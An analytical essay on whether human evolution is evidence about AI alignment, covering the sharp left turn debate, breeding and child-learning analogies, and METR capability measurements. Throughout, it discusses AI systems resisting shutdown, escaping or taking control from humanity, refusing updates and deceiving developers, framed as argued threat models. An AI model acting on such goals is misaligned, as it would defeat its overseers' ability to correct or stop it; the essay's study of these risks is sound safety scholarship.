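For evolution to be the only relevant case, selective breeding, child-rearing and existing AI systems must all be excluded. Selective breeding doesn't qualify, because no breeder has produced a general intelligence. Child-rearing doesn't qualify if a child's learning counts as part of the mind that evolution built. A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay about the sharp left turn asked him whether raising a child was a "real example of intelligence being developed" and, if not, why not. AI systems didn't qualify in 2022 because none had broad enough abilities, but that exclusion has become hard to defend. In 2023, GPT-4 beat most people on a range of difficult exams, though it couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence,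 and its successors are far more capable.

Whether evolution is the only relevant case depends on which features a comparison needs. The divergence and jump claims need a comparison with general intelligence, because intelligence opens the new options. The mismatch and proxy claims apply to any mind shaped by a process that scores it from outside, so an animal or a child may be as good a comparison for them as a species.

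### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, proposed animal breeding as a better comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity. He also agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want to maximise reward. This is close to the mismatch claim, and he accepts it without relying on the evolution analogy.

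He disagrees with Yudkowsky about natural selection, which he considers a weak analogy mainly because people can shape training deliberately. If humans were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to let others correct or stop you), he thinks they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities". He calls this a "much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's, and he mostly asserts it without argument.

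Dog breeders are cleverer than dogs, but developers may one day train systems cleverer than themselves. Christiano's thought experiment addresses this worry in its second half, where the breeders get cleverer along with the people they breed. He hopes for something similar in AI, with rewards coming from a judge that improves alongside the system it judges. If the judges fall behind, the analogy with breeding stops being reassuring at the point where MIRI expects trouble.

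A later essay by a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the idea to dogs. Over roughly ten thousand years, people turned wolves into animals with a strong hormonal response to human faces, smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds selected for aggression. Dogs don't maximise their genetic fitness, but this isn't a failure of breeding, because breeders weren't aiming for it. The essay doesn't claim that superintelligent dogs would be safe, since they might prefer to fill the world with ideal owners who play with them more than we do, and might alter or get rid of us in the process. But people breeding dogs for intelligence would have many generations to breed them for better goals as well.

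Doomimir replies that selective breeding often goes wrong. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations hoped the insects would restrain their breeding, but got insects that ate each other's larvae. Farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop got bullies. Suppose, as an invented example, that five peaceful hens lay five eggs each per week. If one hen bullies the others, she lays six, while each of her four neighbours drops to four and a half. She is the best layer, so the breeder picks her. Once all five hens are bullies, each gains one egg by bullying and loses half an egg to each of the other four, so each lays four. The coop now lays 20 eggs a week instead of 25, although the breeder chose the best layer every time.

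Simplicia agrees that this happens, but says it surprises only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. In the example, a breeder who compared whole coops would have seen 24 eggs in the coop with one bully and 25 in the peaceful one. That is true, but breeders often learn such things by getting them wrong first. Christiano thinks AI developers can also learn a lot from failures before the first attempt that really matters. He accuses Yudkowsky of moving from the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try to the claim that they can learn nothing before it. The hen example supports Christiano, since the fault would have shown up in the egg count long before it ruined a breeder.

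In *The selfish machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication. They are answering Hendrycks's argument about populations of competing AIs, not MIRI's about a single training run, but part of their case also applies to MIRI's. They argue that selection becomes less blind the more it is directed by intelligent agents, who can select for docility and obedience if they want those traits. But they say the danger would be grave if superintelligent AIs were to "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. An AI that escaped breeders less clever than itself would be much harder to bring back than a feral dog.

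Christiano's argument contradicts the view presented in the fourth chapter of MIRI's book, and one reader complained that neither the chapter nor its online supplement answers Christiano. The reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised Christiano's reply as a whole when it appeared. A MIRI staff member who is not a technical researcher then offered an answer, but warned that Yudkowsky and Soares had probably not seen it.

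The staff member argued that training shapes the qualities developers know how to measure, while others can end up anywhere, and gave the tiger's color as an example. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection acted on how tigers looked to deer and left their appearance to everyone else free to drift. Breeders start with a familiar kind of animal that varies in familiar ways, and even so, breeding pugs produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A neural network has no such familiar starting point, so it has far more room to turn out strange.

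The reader replied that this treats every network that passes the tests as equally likely, although training favours simple solutions that fit the data. The reader added that developers can supply billions of examples, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The staff member agreed that the bias towards simple solutions exists and gives some hope, but didn't think it was strong enough to rely on. Both thought nobody yet knows which training data would produce the behaviour people want.

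The objection now has an answer, though not an official one. Instead of the example of humans using condoms, it relies on the idea that whatever you don't measure will drift, which is plausible and applies to breeding as well as to blind selection. But a strange coat colour never made a tiger less competent, and the example doesn't show how often drift in an AI would be towards something dangerous.

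The limits of breeding also favour the optimists. As Simplicia points out, breeders can mostly just strengthen traits already present in the wild animal, because building new ones takes too long. Wolves lived in packs before domestication, so breeders had sociability to work with. A language model starts from random numbers, but it learns the concepts of friendliness and honesty from text before developers begin to reward it.

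### Why people like ice cream

Breeding, like evolution, works over generations, but other critics think the better comparison is what happens within one lifetime. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, wrote *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* in response to Yudkowsky's 2023 appearance on the podcast Bankless. Pope thinks we can learn "roughly nothing" from analogies to evolution about how hard it is to align AI.

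In Pope's explanation of ice cream, selection left people with brain circuits that produce reward in response to sugar, fat and salt. When a modern child eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out again. Companies then profit by making foods that fire the circuits as strongly as possible. Pope sees nothing unexpected in the results of this training, since the child got a reward for doing something and did it more. His lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He adds that this isn't easy, especially because many modern systems learn from a reward function that is itself a trained network, and its makers don't know exactly what it rewards.

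Like Byrnes, Pope compares the genome to the training program and the brain's connections to a network's weights. No skill or taste that a hunter on the savannah acquired passed through the genes into a descendant's brain, so a hunter and a modern child are two separate runs of much the same learning program on different data. People often describe humans instead as one system that trained on the savannah and was then deployed in the modern world, just as a chatbot trains in a laboratory and is then released to the public. Two separately trained systems will usually differ more than one system does when it moves between settings, so Pope thinks the human record makes AI behaviour look less stable than it is.

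Several readers thought this missed the point. One asked whether Pope was simply proposing to use the true reward function, which everyone would do if they knew how. The same reader argued that evolution in effect favoured a liking for nourishing food but could train it only through examples. In those examples, liking sugar and liking nourishment led to the same choices, but they led to different ones when ice cream arrived. Another reader distinguished two kinds of failure. In one, what is learned departs from the reward, as it would if a child who had learned to enjoy licking cold things stuck its tongue to a metal pole in winter. In the other, the reward itself departs from what selection favoured, as with ice cream.

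The distinction between inner and outer failures settles much of the disagreement. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, liking ice cream looks like an outer failure in the design of the rewards, and Pope has shown that it isn't an inner failure of the child's learning. Developers have better tools for dealing with outer failures than natural selection had, since they choose their rewards and can change them without waiting many generations. But they still have to choose rewards that work in situations they haven't imagined.

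Pope's own examples also support the mismatch claim. He thinks that training a network on an objective "almost never" produces a network that aims to maximise it, and he compares GPT models with the human visual system. The brain constantly trains to predict what its eyes will see next, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions easier. He later softened this, because the brain's own activity feeds into its rewards and people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. Still, he and Yudkowsky agree that minds don't usually want their training signal. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning, but Pope thinks it is harmless because he never wanted an AI that wants to predict text.

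If AI training resembles human learning, an AI will come to like the kinds of thing that earned it reward, and those likings can be about real things in the world. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that some people care deeply about dogs, so there must be some way to build a mind that cares about dogs. The comparison with human learning also has weaknesses, since nobody chooses a child's reward circuits, and a child can find it rewarding to lie to or humiliate other people. Charlie Steiner, answering CuriousApe11's question about the two processes, adds that future systems may do a lot of meta-learning, in which an outer process trains a system to be a good learner. For those systems, evolution might be the better analogy.

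### A taste of bear fat

Part of the proxy claim is that a mind's wants will be hard to predict, and MIRI's favourite evidence for this is ice cream. On the podcast, Yudkowsky said that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. A reader pointed out that this is false. Ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Honey is 82% sugar, so an equal mixture of honey and animal fat is 41% sugar and about 50% fat, and people on the savannah could have made it. Yudkowsky conceded the point but said that the analogy had, if anything, become more meaningful, because people prefer a food with less of what selection supposedly taught them to want, and they prefer it frozen. The book uses this new version of the example, comparing ice cream with bear fat mixed with honey and salt.

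*And it was surprisingly good* recounts how one blogger served rendered bear fat with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers to about ten people at a gathering of writers. Six filled in a survey that asked them to rate the snack and ice cream out of ten. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one gave both a ten. Both foods averaged 8.5. Only people willing to try bear fat took part, they compared it with a memory of ice cream, and its novelty may have raised its score. Yudkowsky was unimpressed and asked why nobody was selling it if a third of tasters preferred it to ice cream. The blogger replied that bears are hard to obtain in large numbers.

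Another commenter thought that aliens could have come much closer with a few minutes' effort. Any species that farms will mass-produce what is easy to farm, which rules out bears and suggests cream and plant sugar. A meal of pure fat makes people feel sick, whereas the fat in cream is spread through water in small droplets and is easier to digest. Others objected that this reasoning is easy in hindsight, and that the aliens would first have needed to know about parasites, digestion and cattle. Both sides are partly right, since the general forecast that people would enjoy fat, sugar and salt was good, even for bear fat, but trying to forecast a particular dessert would have been hopeless.

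Simplicia similarly thinks that aliens who watched our ancestors could have predicted a civilisation that cares about sex, sugar and fun and not about gene frequencies. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have predicted this, but says they would also foresee that chatbots will come to care about three things whose names have no translation into human language. His joke assumes what he needs to show, which is that chatbots will end up with values foreign to humans.

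Doomimir and Simplicia disagree about how precisely an AI's goals must be specified for people to survive. Doomimir supposes that it takes 100 bits of information. Each bit halves the possibilities, so developers would have to hit a target of one part in 2^100, or about one in 10^30, and he thinks patient training gains them a few bits at most. Simplicia suspects that the target is more forgiving. She asks how much it would matter if a plausible reconstruction of Shakespeare's lost plays weren't exact. If she is right, a forecast at the level of "fat, sugar and salt" may be good enough. Human evolution can't settle the disagreement, because it shows how far people's wants strayed from natural selection's target, not how far an AI's could stray from ours before the result became unbearable.

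### Ev's surprise

Byrnes agrees with critics that evolution is a poor model of how people will build AGI, and he doesn't find it useful for the proxy claim either. He thinks the claim is true anyway, at least for the kinds of AGI he expects. He argues for it using only within-lifetime learning and a competent designer, in his story of Ev, the demigod who designs humans to spread their genes.

Ev stands for the programmers, and learning within a lifetime again corresponds to the training run. Ev leaving her humans alone for 100,000 years stands for AGIs acting on their own judgment and inventing technology without detailed human approval, which Byrnes thinks will probably happen eventually. Ev chooses her humans' drives carefully, and even makes sugar less pleasurable when the stomach is full.

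Her humans' descendants surprise her anyway. Some care intensely about things she could not have listed beforehand, such as where Jupiter is in the sky or which tattoos to get. Others dislike the drives she gave them and alter them, taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger or Adderall to sharpen their attention. The world also fills up with things she never considered that trigger those drives, from cola to social media.

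Natural selection illustrates less clearly what happens when a mind can change its own drives, which may be the most important case for AI. A designer can test how a drive affects behavior, but it is harder to test what a mind will do about that drive once it can edit it. An AI might try to get rid of a carefully installed reluctance to deceive people, as a person might with an inconvenient appetite. Or it might protect the reluctance, as most people would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children. People do both with their evolved drives. Pope expects the protective response to be common, because people with good values usually avoid what would corrupt them.

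Pope and Byrnes agree that ice cream and video games trigger the human reward system as its design implies. They disagree about whether designers can foresee everything their reward systems will end up rewarding. Ev, Byrnes's personification of evolution, couldn't, though he admits that we can fault her in hindsight. As one of Pope's critics points out, people choose the rewarding mechanism, not each reward. Once an AI leaves the training data its makers selected and keeps learning from what it meets, those makers are in nearly the same position as natural selection was.

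The story about Ev depends on the AI learning from rewards out in the world. A commenter asked why it would need to learn that way, and suggested logging whatever surprises the systems in use, building those events into a simulator, and retraining in batches with rewards that reflect what the designers want. Most language models now work in a similar way, with weights that stay fixed between releases, whereas Ev had no chance to retrain and release again. If developers keep that chance, the story loses much of its force, but it regains that force if AIs learn continuously or become powerful enough to refuse an update.

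Another limitation of Byrnes's story is that it isn't a second observation. Byrnes takes the same species that natural selection made and supposes that a designer would have given it much the same drives. This shows that the proxy claim doesn't depend on the designer being stupid, but it can't show how often a careful designer would fail, because nobody has watched one try.

### What a single case can prove

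The human case is enough to support the mismatch claim, which is about what can happen. It isn't enough to show that a mismatch will probably happen in AI, because that depends on how often mismatches occur. Similarly, seeing one bridge fall proves that bridges can fall but doesn't tell you what fraction of them do.

Laplace's rule of succession is an old rule for such problems. If you begin by thinking every frequency equally likely, and then see *n* failures in *n* tries, the probability of failure on the next try is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One failure in one try gives two thirds. The probability exceeds MIRI's 90% only after nine failures without a success. The rule also assumes that all the tries are of the same kind, and people dispute whether evolution and AI training are.

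The commenter who asked Soares about raising children also argued that AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways and not in others, and that any solution to alignment will have to use at least one of the differences. If natural selection failed, a process that matched it in every relevant way would fail too. The commenter concluded that pointing to humans can't show which plans make good use of a difference. Finding that out requires examining the differences themselves.

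This doesn't show that a workable difference exists. Doomimir would say that developers have to prove that their difference is relevant, not just mention it, and he'd be right. Developers whose plan relies on gradient descent being faster than natural selection, for example, have to explain why speed would help give an AI the intended goal, since speed alone might only produce the wrong goal sooner. But the logical point does mean that "Evolution failed, so your plan will fail" is not an argument against a plan until somebody adds that the plan shares the cause of evolution's failure.

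How much the human case should change a person's mind depends on how likely that shared cause is, and a calculation can show by how much. **All the inputs are invented**, and only the pattern matters. Suppose there are two possibilities: either misalignment is the norm when an optimiser produces a capable mind, or it isn't. If evolution and AI training share the mechanism that matters, then human divergence from genetic fitness had a probability of 0.8 if misalignment is the norm and 0.2 if it isn't. If they don't share it, what happened to humans has no bearing on AI, and the probability of divergence was 0.5 either way. Let *s* be the chance that they share the mechanism. Then

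probability of human divergence if misalignment is the norm = 0.8*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)

probability of human divergence if it isn't = 0.2*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)

With *s* at one half, these come to 0.65 and 0.35. A starting point of 0.9 then becomes (0.9 × 0.65) / (0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35) = 0.585 / 0.62, or about 0.94. The same calculation works for other starting points and other values of *s*.

| Probability before considering humans | After, if *s* = 1 | After, if *s* = 0.5 | After, if *s* = 0.1 |
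|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Someone who starts at 0.5 and is sure of the shared mechanism moves to 0.8. To reach 0.9 with these inputs, that person would have to start at about 0.69, and someone who gave the shared mechanism an even chance would have to start at about 0.83. Anyone as confident as MIRI's leadership therefore either thinks human divergence would have been very surprising if alignment were easy, or got most of their confidence from elsewhere. The obvious candidate is Yudkowsky's "deep theoretical reasons." Some people who share his conclusion say the analogy didn't originally convince them or the people who use it.

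The bottom row also explains why the two sides find each other so exasperating. The human case fits what somebody already at 0.9 expected, so it hardly changes their view, and objections to it seem beside the point. For a sceptic at 0.1, the human case would matter a good deal if the mechanism were certainly shared, so the sceptic keeps disputing the similarity between the two processes.

Adding other cases changes the calculation. Suppose someone treated dogs as equally strong evidence in the other direction, with an outcome four times as likely if misalignment is *not* the norm. Dogs would then exactly cancel the human case. Hardly anyone should give dogs that much weight, because they aren't general intelligences and the hens and the insects should be counted too. But it would be just as arbitrary to give the human case full weight and every other case none. There have also been billions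 of human childhoods, many of which we can study in detail, whereas the relevant part of our evolution happened once and left few records. But childhoods aren't independent trials, because all the children had nearly the same genome. We can therefore learn much more from them about one kind of learner than about learners in general.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to reasoning from a broad class of cases when evidence about the particular one is available. Most wars have killed and wounded fewer than a million people, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that the war between Russia and Ukraine has too. Almost any direct evidence about that war would count for more. On this view, evidence about how AI training shapes goals should come from AI systems that people have trained.

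The comparison works if today's systems are similar enough to the superintelligence MIRI fears. Doomimir doesn't think they are. When Simplicia remarks that training with human feedback seems to be working pretty well, he answers that of course it does, because developers have optimised the system to seem good to her. He adds that humans on the savannah would also have seemed to be doing a good job of spreading their genes.

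## Whether abilities outrun alignment

The jump claim is that abilities spread suddenly to new fields and alignment does not spread with them. Unlike the other four claims, it draws on what people can do, whereas contraception and ice cream are evidence about what people want. Natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for rocketry, yet their descendants walked on the Moon with brains that had hardly changed. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger infers that once anybody can build an AI with this sort of general intelligence, it will probably outperform people by a wide margin "immediately (or very quickly)".

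The claim is that an AI's abilities will rise sharply and extend to fields far from its training, and that its alignment will fail when this happens. Either prediction could come true without the other. If abilities rose sharply but alignment held, developers would have a very powerful system that still did what they meant. If alignment failed but abilities rose slowly, the first failures would occur in systems too weak to do much harm, and developers would have time to study them. MIRI's warning that the first serious failure will also be the last depends on something like both predictions.

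### Why reasoning would carry over

Soares bases the second prediction on what he calls an "attractor well". A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and Soares thinks many different kinds of training lead minds to good reasoning in the same way. Video games, physics problems and negotiations all reward accurate beliefs and sensible plans, and the same few principles produce both in every domain. But the well has a "free parameter", which is the goal the mind uses its reasoning for. A chess program that looks many moves ahead can search for ways to win or, with one sign reversed, for ways to lose, and improving the search doesn't change which one it looks for.

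*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay written at the AI company Goodfire, develops the idea by starting with mistakes that engineers make in training. If they mean to have a model memorise weather records but load the Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model won't know the weather, but it will still know more than it did before. If they mean to teach sincerity but their examples reward agreeableness, the model learns agreeableness. Nearly any training improves general ability, but only well-aimed training gives a system the intended values.

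The essay then considers the model after training. It may have learned a false rule that answers to problems with logarithms begin with a 2. Eventually its simulation of a suspension bridge goes wrong, and it traces the error to the rule and drops it. A desire to make people psychologically dependent on it is not corrected this way, because although the model may notice the desire, it uses the desires it already has to decide whether to keep it. Humans are similar. A student whose adrenaline spikes in a maths test, as it would at the sight of a tiger, tries to calm down but feels no need to bring sexual desire back into line with reproduction.

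The same reasoning explains Soares's story of the imagined developer OpenMind, in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable. Its training not to fool itself survives, because anything that makes plans does better with accurate beliefs. Its training to accept shutdown fails, because a system can nearly always pursue its goal better if it is still running. Soares compares such restraints to arithmetic errors, which do not survive once somebody understands arithmetic. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky similarly compares training an AI to accept shutdown to training a system on sums until it grasps addition, then training it to answer 555 to 222 + 222. He thinks the exception might hold for the sums in the training set but would very probably fail on new ones.

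This is a good reason to worry about restraints that work against an AI's own goal, but a much weaker reason to worry about the goal itself. The goal is a free parameter, and better reasoning moves it neither towards human good nor away from it. If OpenMind's system had wanted what its operators described, becoming cleverer would have made it better at providing it. Soares writes that the leap *reveals* the system's alignment to be shallow, so he assumes that it was shallow beforehand. His argument explains why nothing would repair a faulty goal, but the case that the goal will be faulty has to come from the mismatch and proxy claims.

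### Learning that died with the learner

Quintin Pope's 2023 reply to MIRI on this question won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Pope disputes the first prediction. He proposes an explanation for the human leap and argues that the same thing cannot happen to AI.

Pope starts with an ordinary animal species. Its members learn throughout their lives, but that learning dies with them, and only the mix of genes passes on, slightly altered. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. On those assumptions, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step that natural selection takes.

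Humans keep some of what they learn by teaching their children. Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its culture. That would still be the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than the genes. On this account, human brains had been learning very quickly all along and did not suddenly become far better. Culture preserved some of what they learned, whereas in most species everything an individual learns is lost at death.

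Pope argues that AI training has no such reserve. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the weights it produces, rather than letting a system learn for a billion steps, deleting it, and then adjusting its design by one step. They do start each new model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computation as the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about 11% as much as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on). Even perfect reuse of the old work would therefore add little.

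Pope thinks that if we understand why humans leapt ahead, and the reason does not apply to AI, we should stop mentioning evolution when forecasting the speed of AI progress. He illustrates this with a joke about a car maker called EVO-Inc, whose cars sometimes explode. Other car makers investigate and find that insane space clowns run the company and fit landmines as hubcaps. The explosions were real, but they are no evidence about whether other companies' cars will explode.

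Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, in which AIs might speed up AI research or gather new training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap in ability and easier to study beforehand. To support this, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, such as better ways of dividing computation between a model's size and its data. He expects that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, and suggests that researchers test randomly chosen pairs from the 88 possible. He is more worried about AIs that choose their own data, because he thinks a model gets its values mostly from data and hardly at all from the details of its architecture.

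Pope's numbers are guesses, but the gap is so large that errors of a factor of 100 would not close it. The historical part of his argument is less secure. Another critic objected that animals could pass on learning long before humans did, including by imitation and parental teaching. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches the same action, which suggests that a good deal of copying was already possible. If passing on learning is so valuable, it is odd that so many species did not take advantage of it. Perhaps humans leapt ahead because they stumbled upon some particular cultural invention, and nobody knows whether there is an equivalent for AIs to find. A reader also asked why human abilities jumped a second time, long after culture began, when enough people came to live together. These objections leave open the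 possibility of a leap in AI abilities, but they do not make one likely.

### What the human leap is still evidence of

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope's standard of evidence would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, because the mechanism behind a past case hardly ever carries over exactly. He also finds Pope's conditions for a human-style leap too strict. Pope says a developer would have to create an inner learner deliberately, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it wholly unsupervised. Mowshowitz answers that intentions do not matter, that the inner learner need only be better at the relevant things, and that the supervision need only be too weak. For example, natural selection has always supervised human culture, since celibate monastic movements limited their own size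 and cultures with few children still do, but this has not kept culture aimed at reproduction.

Mowshowitz's more interesting objection is that Pope's two remaining routes to a fast takeoff resemble culture. When AIs help with AI research, they work out how to train other AIs, much as people worked out how to train their children. He grants that the change might come in stages, with AIs taking over some research roles before others. But he thinks that even if it took a few years, it would be sharp enough compared with the decades of the computer age, the centuries of industry and the millennia of farming.

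He ends with a thought experiment in which civilisation took millions of years to arrive, with steady gains throughout, and people consciously worked to spread their genes. He writes that it would be crazy not to let that affect our expectations about AI, so what really happened must count as evidence too. The logic is correct, and it refutes the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence. But how much evidence evolution provides depends on the chance that it shares the mechanism with AI development, and Pope has given a specific reason to think that chance is small for the speed of the leap. One reply in the discussion was that the imagined world may be impossible, and that being able to write a story about it is no sign that it is possible.

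On the second prediction, Mowshowitz expects large enough gains in ability to break alignment under every known technique. A reader in the same discussion objected that nearly all the evidence so far pointed the other way, since more capable models had been easier to work with and the old techniques usually worked better on them. Another replied that the evidence would look the same if a system were deceiving its developers. Applying a technique unchanged to a stronger model can also give worse results, because the stronger model exploits the flaws in its reward more thoroughly.

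### Judging and doing

The strongest case against the second prediction is Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), which reverses MIRI's slogan. It starts from an aside in a paper about training language models with human feedback. Such training often uses two networks, a policy that writes answers and a reward model that predicts how highly a person would rate them. The aside was a conjecture that the reward model usually handles new cases better than the policy does.

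Millidge gives several reasons to believe this holds in general. A reward model can be very small, sometimes a single layer on top of a large language model, so judging seems to require little beyond what the model already knows. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in situations new to them, years before they can get it. An AI can also judge cautiously by treating anything it is unsure about as bad, whereas uncertainty about how to do something makes it fail. Steven Byrnes uses himself as an example, since he does not know how to make a super-plague but is against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do.

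Millidge and MIRI are partly talking about different things. Soares worries about what moves the AI to act, while most of Millidge's reasons concern how well it can tell what people would approve of. Both could be right about the same system, which would then judge human wishes superbly but pursue something else. Millidge admits he does not fully understand how to make values drive behaviour in the kind of system he has in mind. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find the reward model's weak spots, especially when the policy is much larger, as it usually is. His evidence that a small model can judge well is therefore also a reason to think the judge may be easy to fool.

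Human raters also sometimes fail to recognise what they want. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* describes a hypothetical AI with something like human empathy, which pauses during training to wonder whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best way to do good. It would score a little lower than an AI with a stranger goal that just did the calculus. If so, training would select against the better character before the AI met any new situation. Developers could change their scoring if they noticed, but the example shows a way for alignment to fail that a good sense of right and wrong would not prevent.

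### Who checks the new ideas

In early 2025, Byrnes tried to reconcile the two sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a long review of the dispute. He thinks they disagree because they picture different amounts of supervision.

Byrnes divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. In his example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them any new data. He calls the talent that makes this possible "discernment", a sense of whether an idea is plausible and coherent. It improves with practice, even without correct answers to check against. AI systems can get perfect feedback on chess moves, formal proofs and many programming problems, but not on military strategy, moral philosophy or running a business.

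Byrnes says Pope's account of culture covers only how ideas pass between people. A language model receives enormous numbers of human ideas, so by that measure it has already made the leap that humans made. Byrnes thinks the other two ingredients matter more, and that the AI systems available when he wrote did not combine all three to any significant degree. He also rejects the suggestion that an AI would need to gather new experimental data to go far beyond what people know. Some scientists learn far more from each measurement than others, and he says that in his own field, neuroscience, useful data often sits unanalysed in existing papers.

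A mind with all three ingredients changes its own circumstances. Humans invented the condoms and video games that pulled their behaviour away from reproduction, and Byrnes agrees with MIRI that humans kept getting corrective feedback from the world on their plans but not on their aims. If a person gives the AI feedback on each new option, its motives never change much without correction, and Millidge's argument works. But if the AI goes round the loop by itself for a long time, its motives have to survive repeated upheavals in its ideas.

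This explains the dispute better than either side's slogan does. In Byrnes's version of the analogy, the demigod Ev, who stands for natural selection, left humans alone for 100,000 years. The human case is therefore evidence about an unsupervised loop, and its relevance to AI depends on how long developers will leave AIs unsupervised.

Byrnes expects AI abilities to outrun alignment eventually, and none of the usual reassurances fully satisfies him. He thinks good motives might persist, though not by default, when an AI works on a narrow problem, such as designing a protein that folds into a given shape. He is unsure about Soares's argument that solving hard problems requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it wants. He also thinks obedient AIs would not be enough for a good future. Researchers already choose to do dangerous work on viruses, often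 with government money, and an AI that only served human preferences would help them do it. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, although his reasons rely on evolution much less than Soares's do.

His argument does not require the change to be sudden. He guesses that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and that people will waste that time.

### A leap or a steep climb

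In 2022 Soares said he could imagine AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, and that seeing this might change his mind. He didn't say which thresholds, so no one can check whether AI has passed them, but there are now several years of measurements to compare with his prediction.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original data showed a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, with the length doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, estimates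 that the length has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

METR also compared different curves for models released up to March 2025. A steady exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. The climb was steady up to then and later became steeper, but the record shows nothing like the moment when one of OpenMind's systems suddenly masters physics and psychology. METR's tests might miss such a jump now, though. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few tasks that are long enough. In the January version, it had measured how long people actually took on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

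In November 2026, METR published a broader set of tests under a title stating that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The gains are uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for what Byrnes means by discernment, and neither has an automatic check. This supports his view that the missing ingredient is still partly absent, even though AI has advanced enormously on problems where a computer can verify the answer.

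The change most relevant to a leap is that AI now speeds up AI research, the first of the routes Pope left open. From August to October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

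A doubled pace isn't a leap in itself. What matters is whether each gain makes the next one come sooner. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI ability doubles in four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, there will be five in 20 months, and ability will have risen 32-fold. If each takes 80% as long as the one before, the times add up to

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

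for an unlimited number of doublings. Something would stop the process before then, but up to that point it would look a lot like Soares's turn. At the beginning the two cases are hard to tell apart, since the second doubling differs by less than a month.

Commentators read the Anthropic findings very differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also sees no clear bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He has moved only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Naam (2026), in *The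 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that projections based on METR's benchmark, for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, are 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's internal figure.

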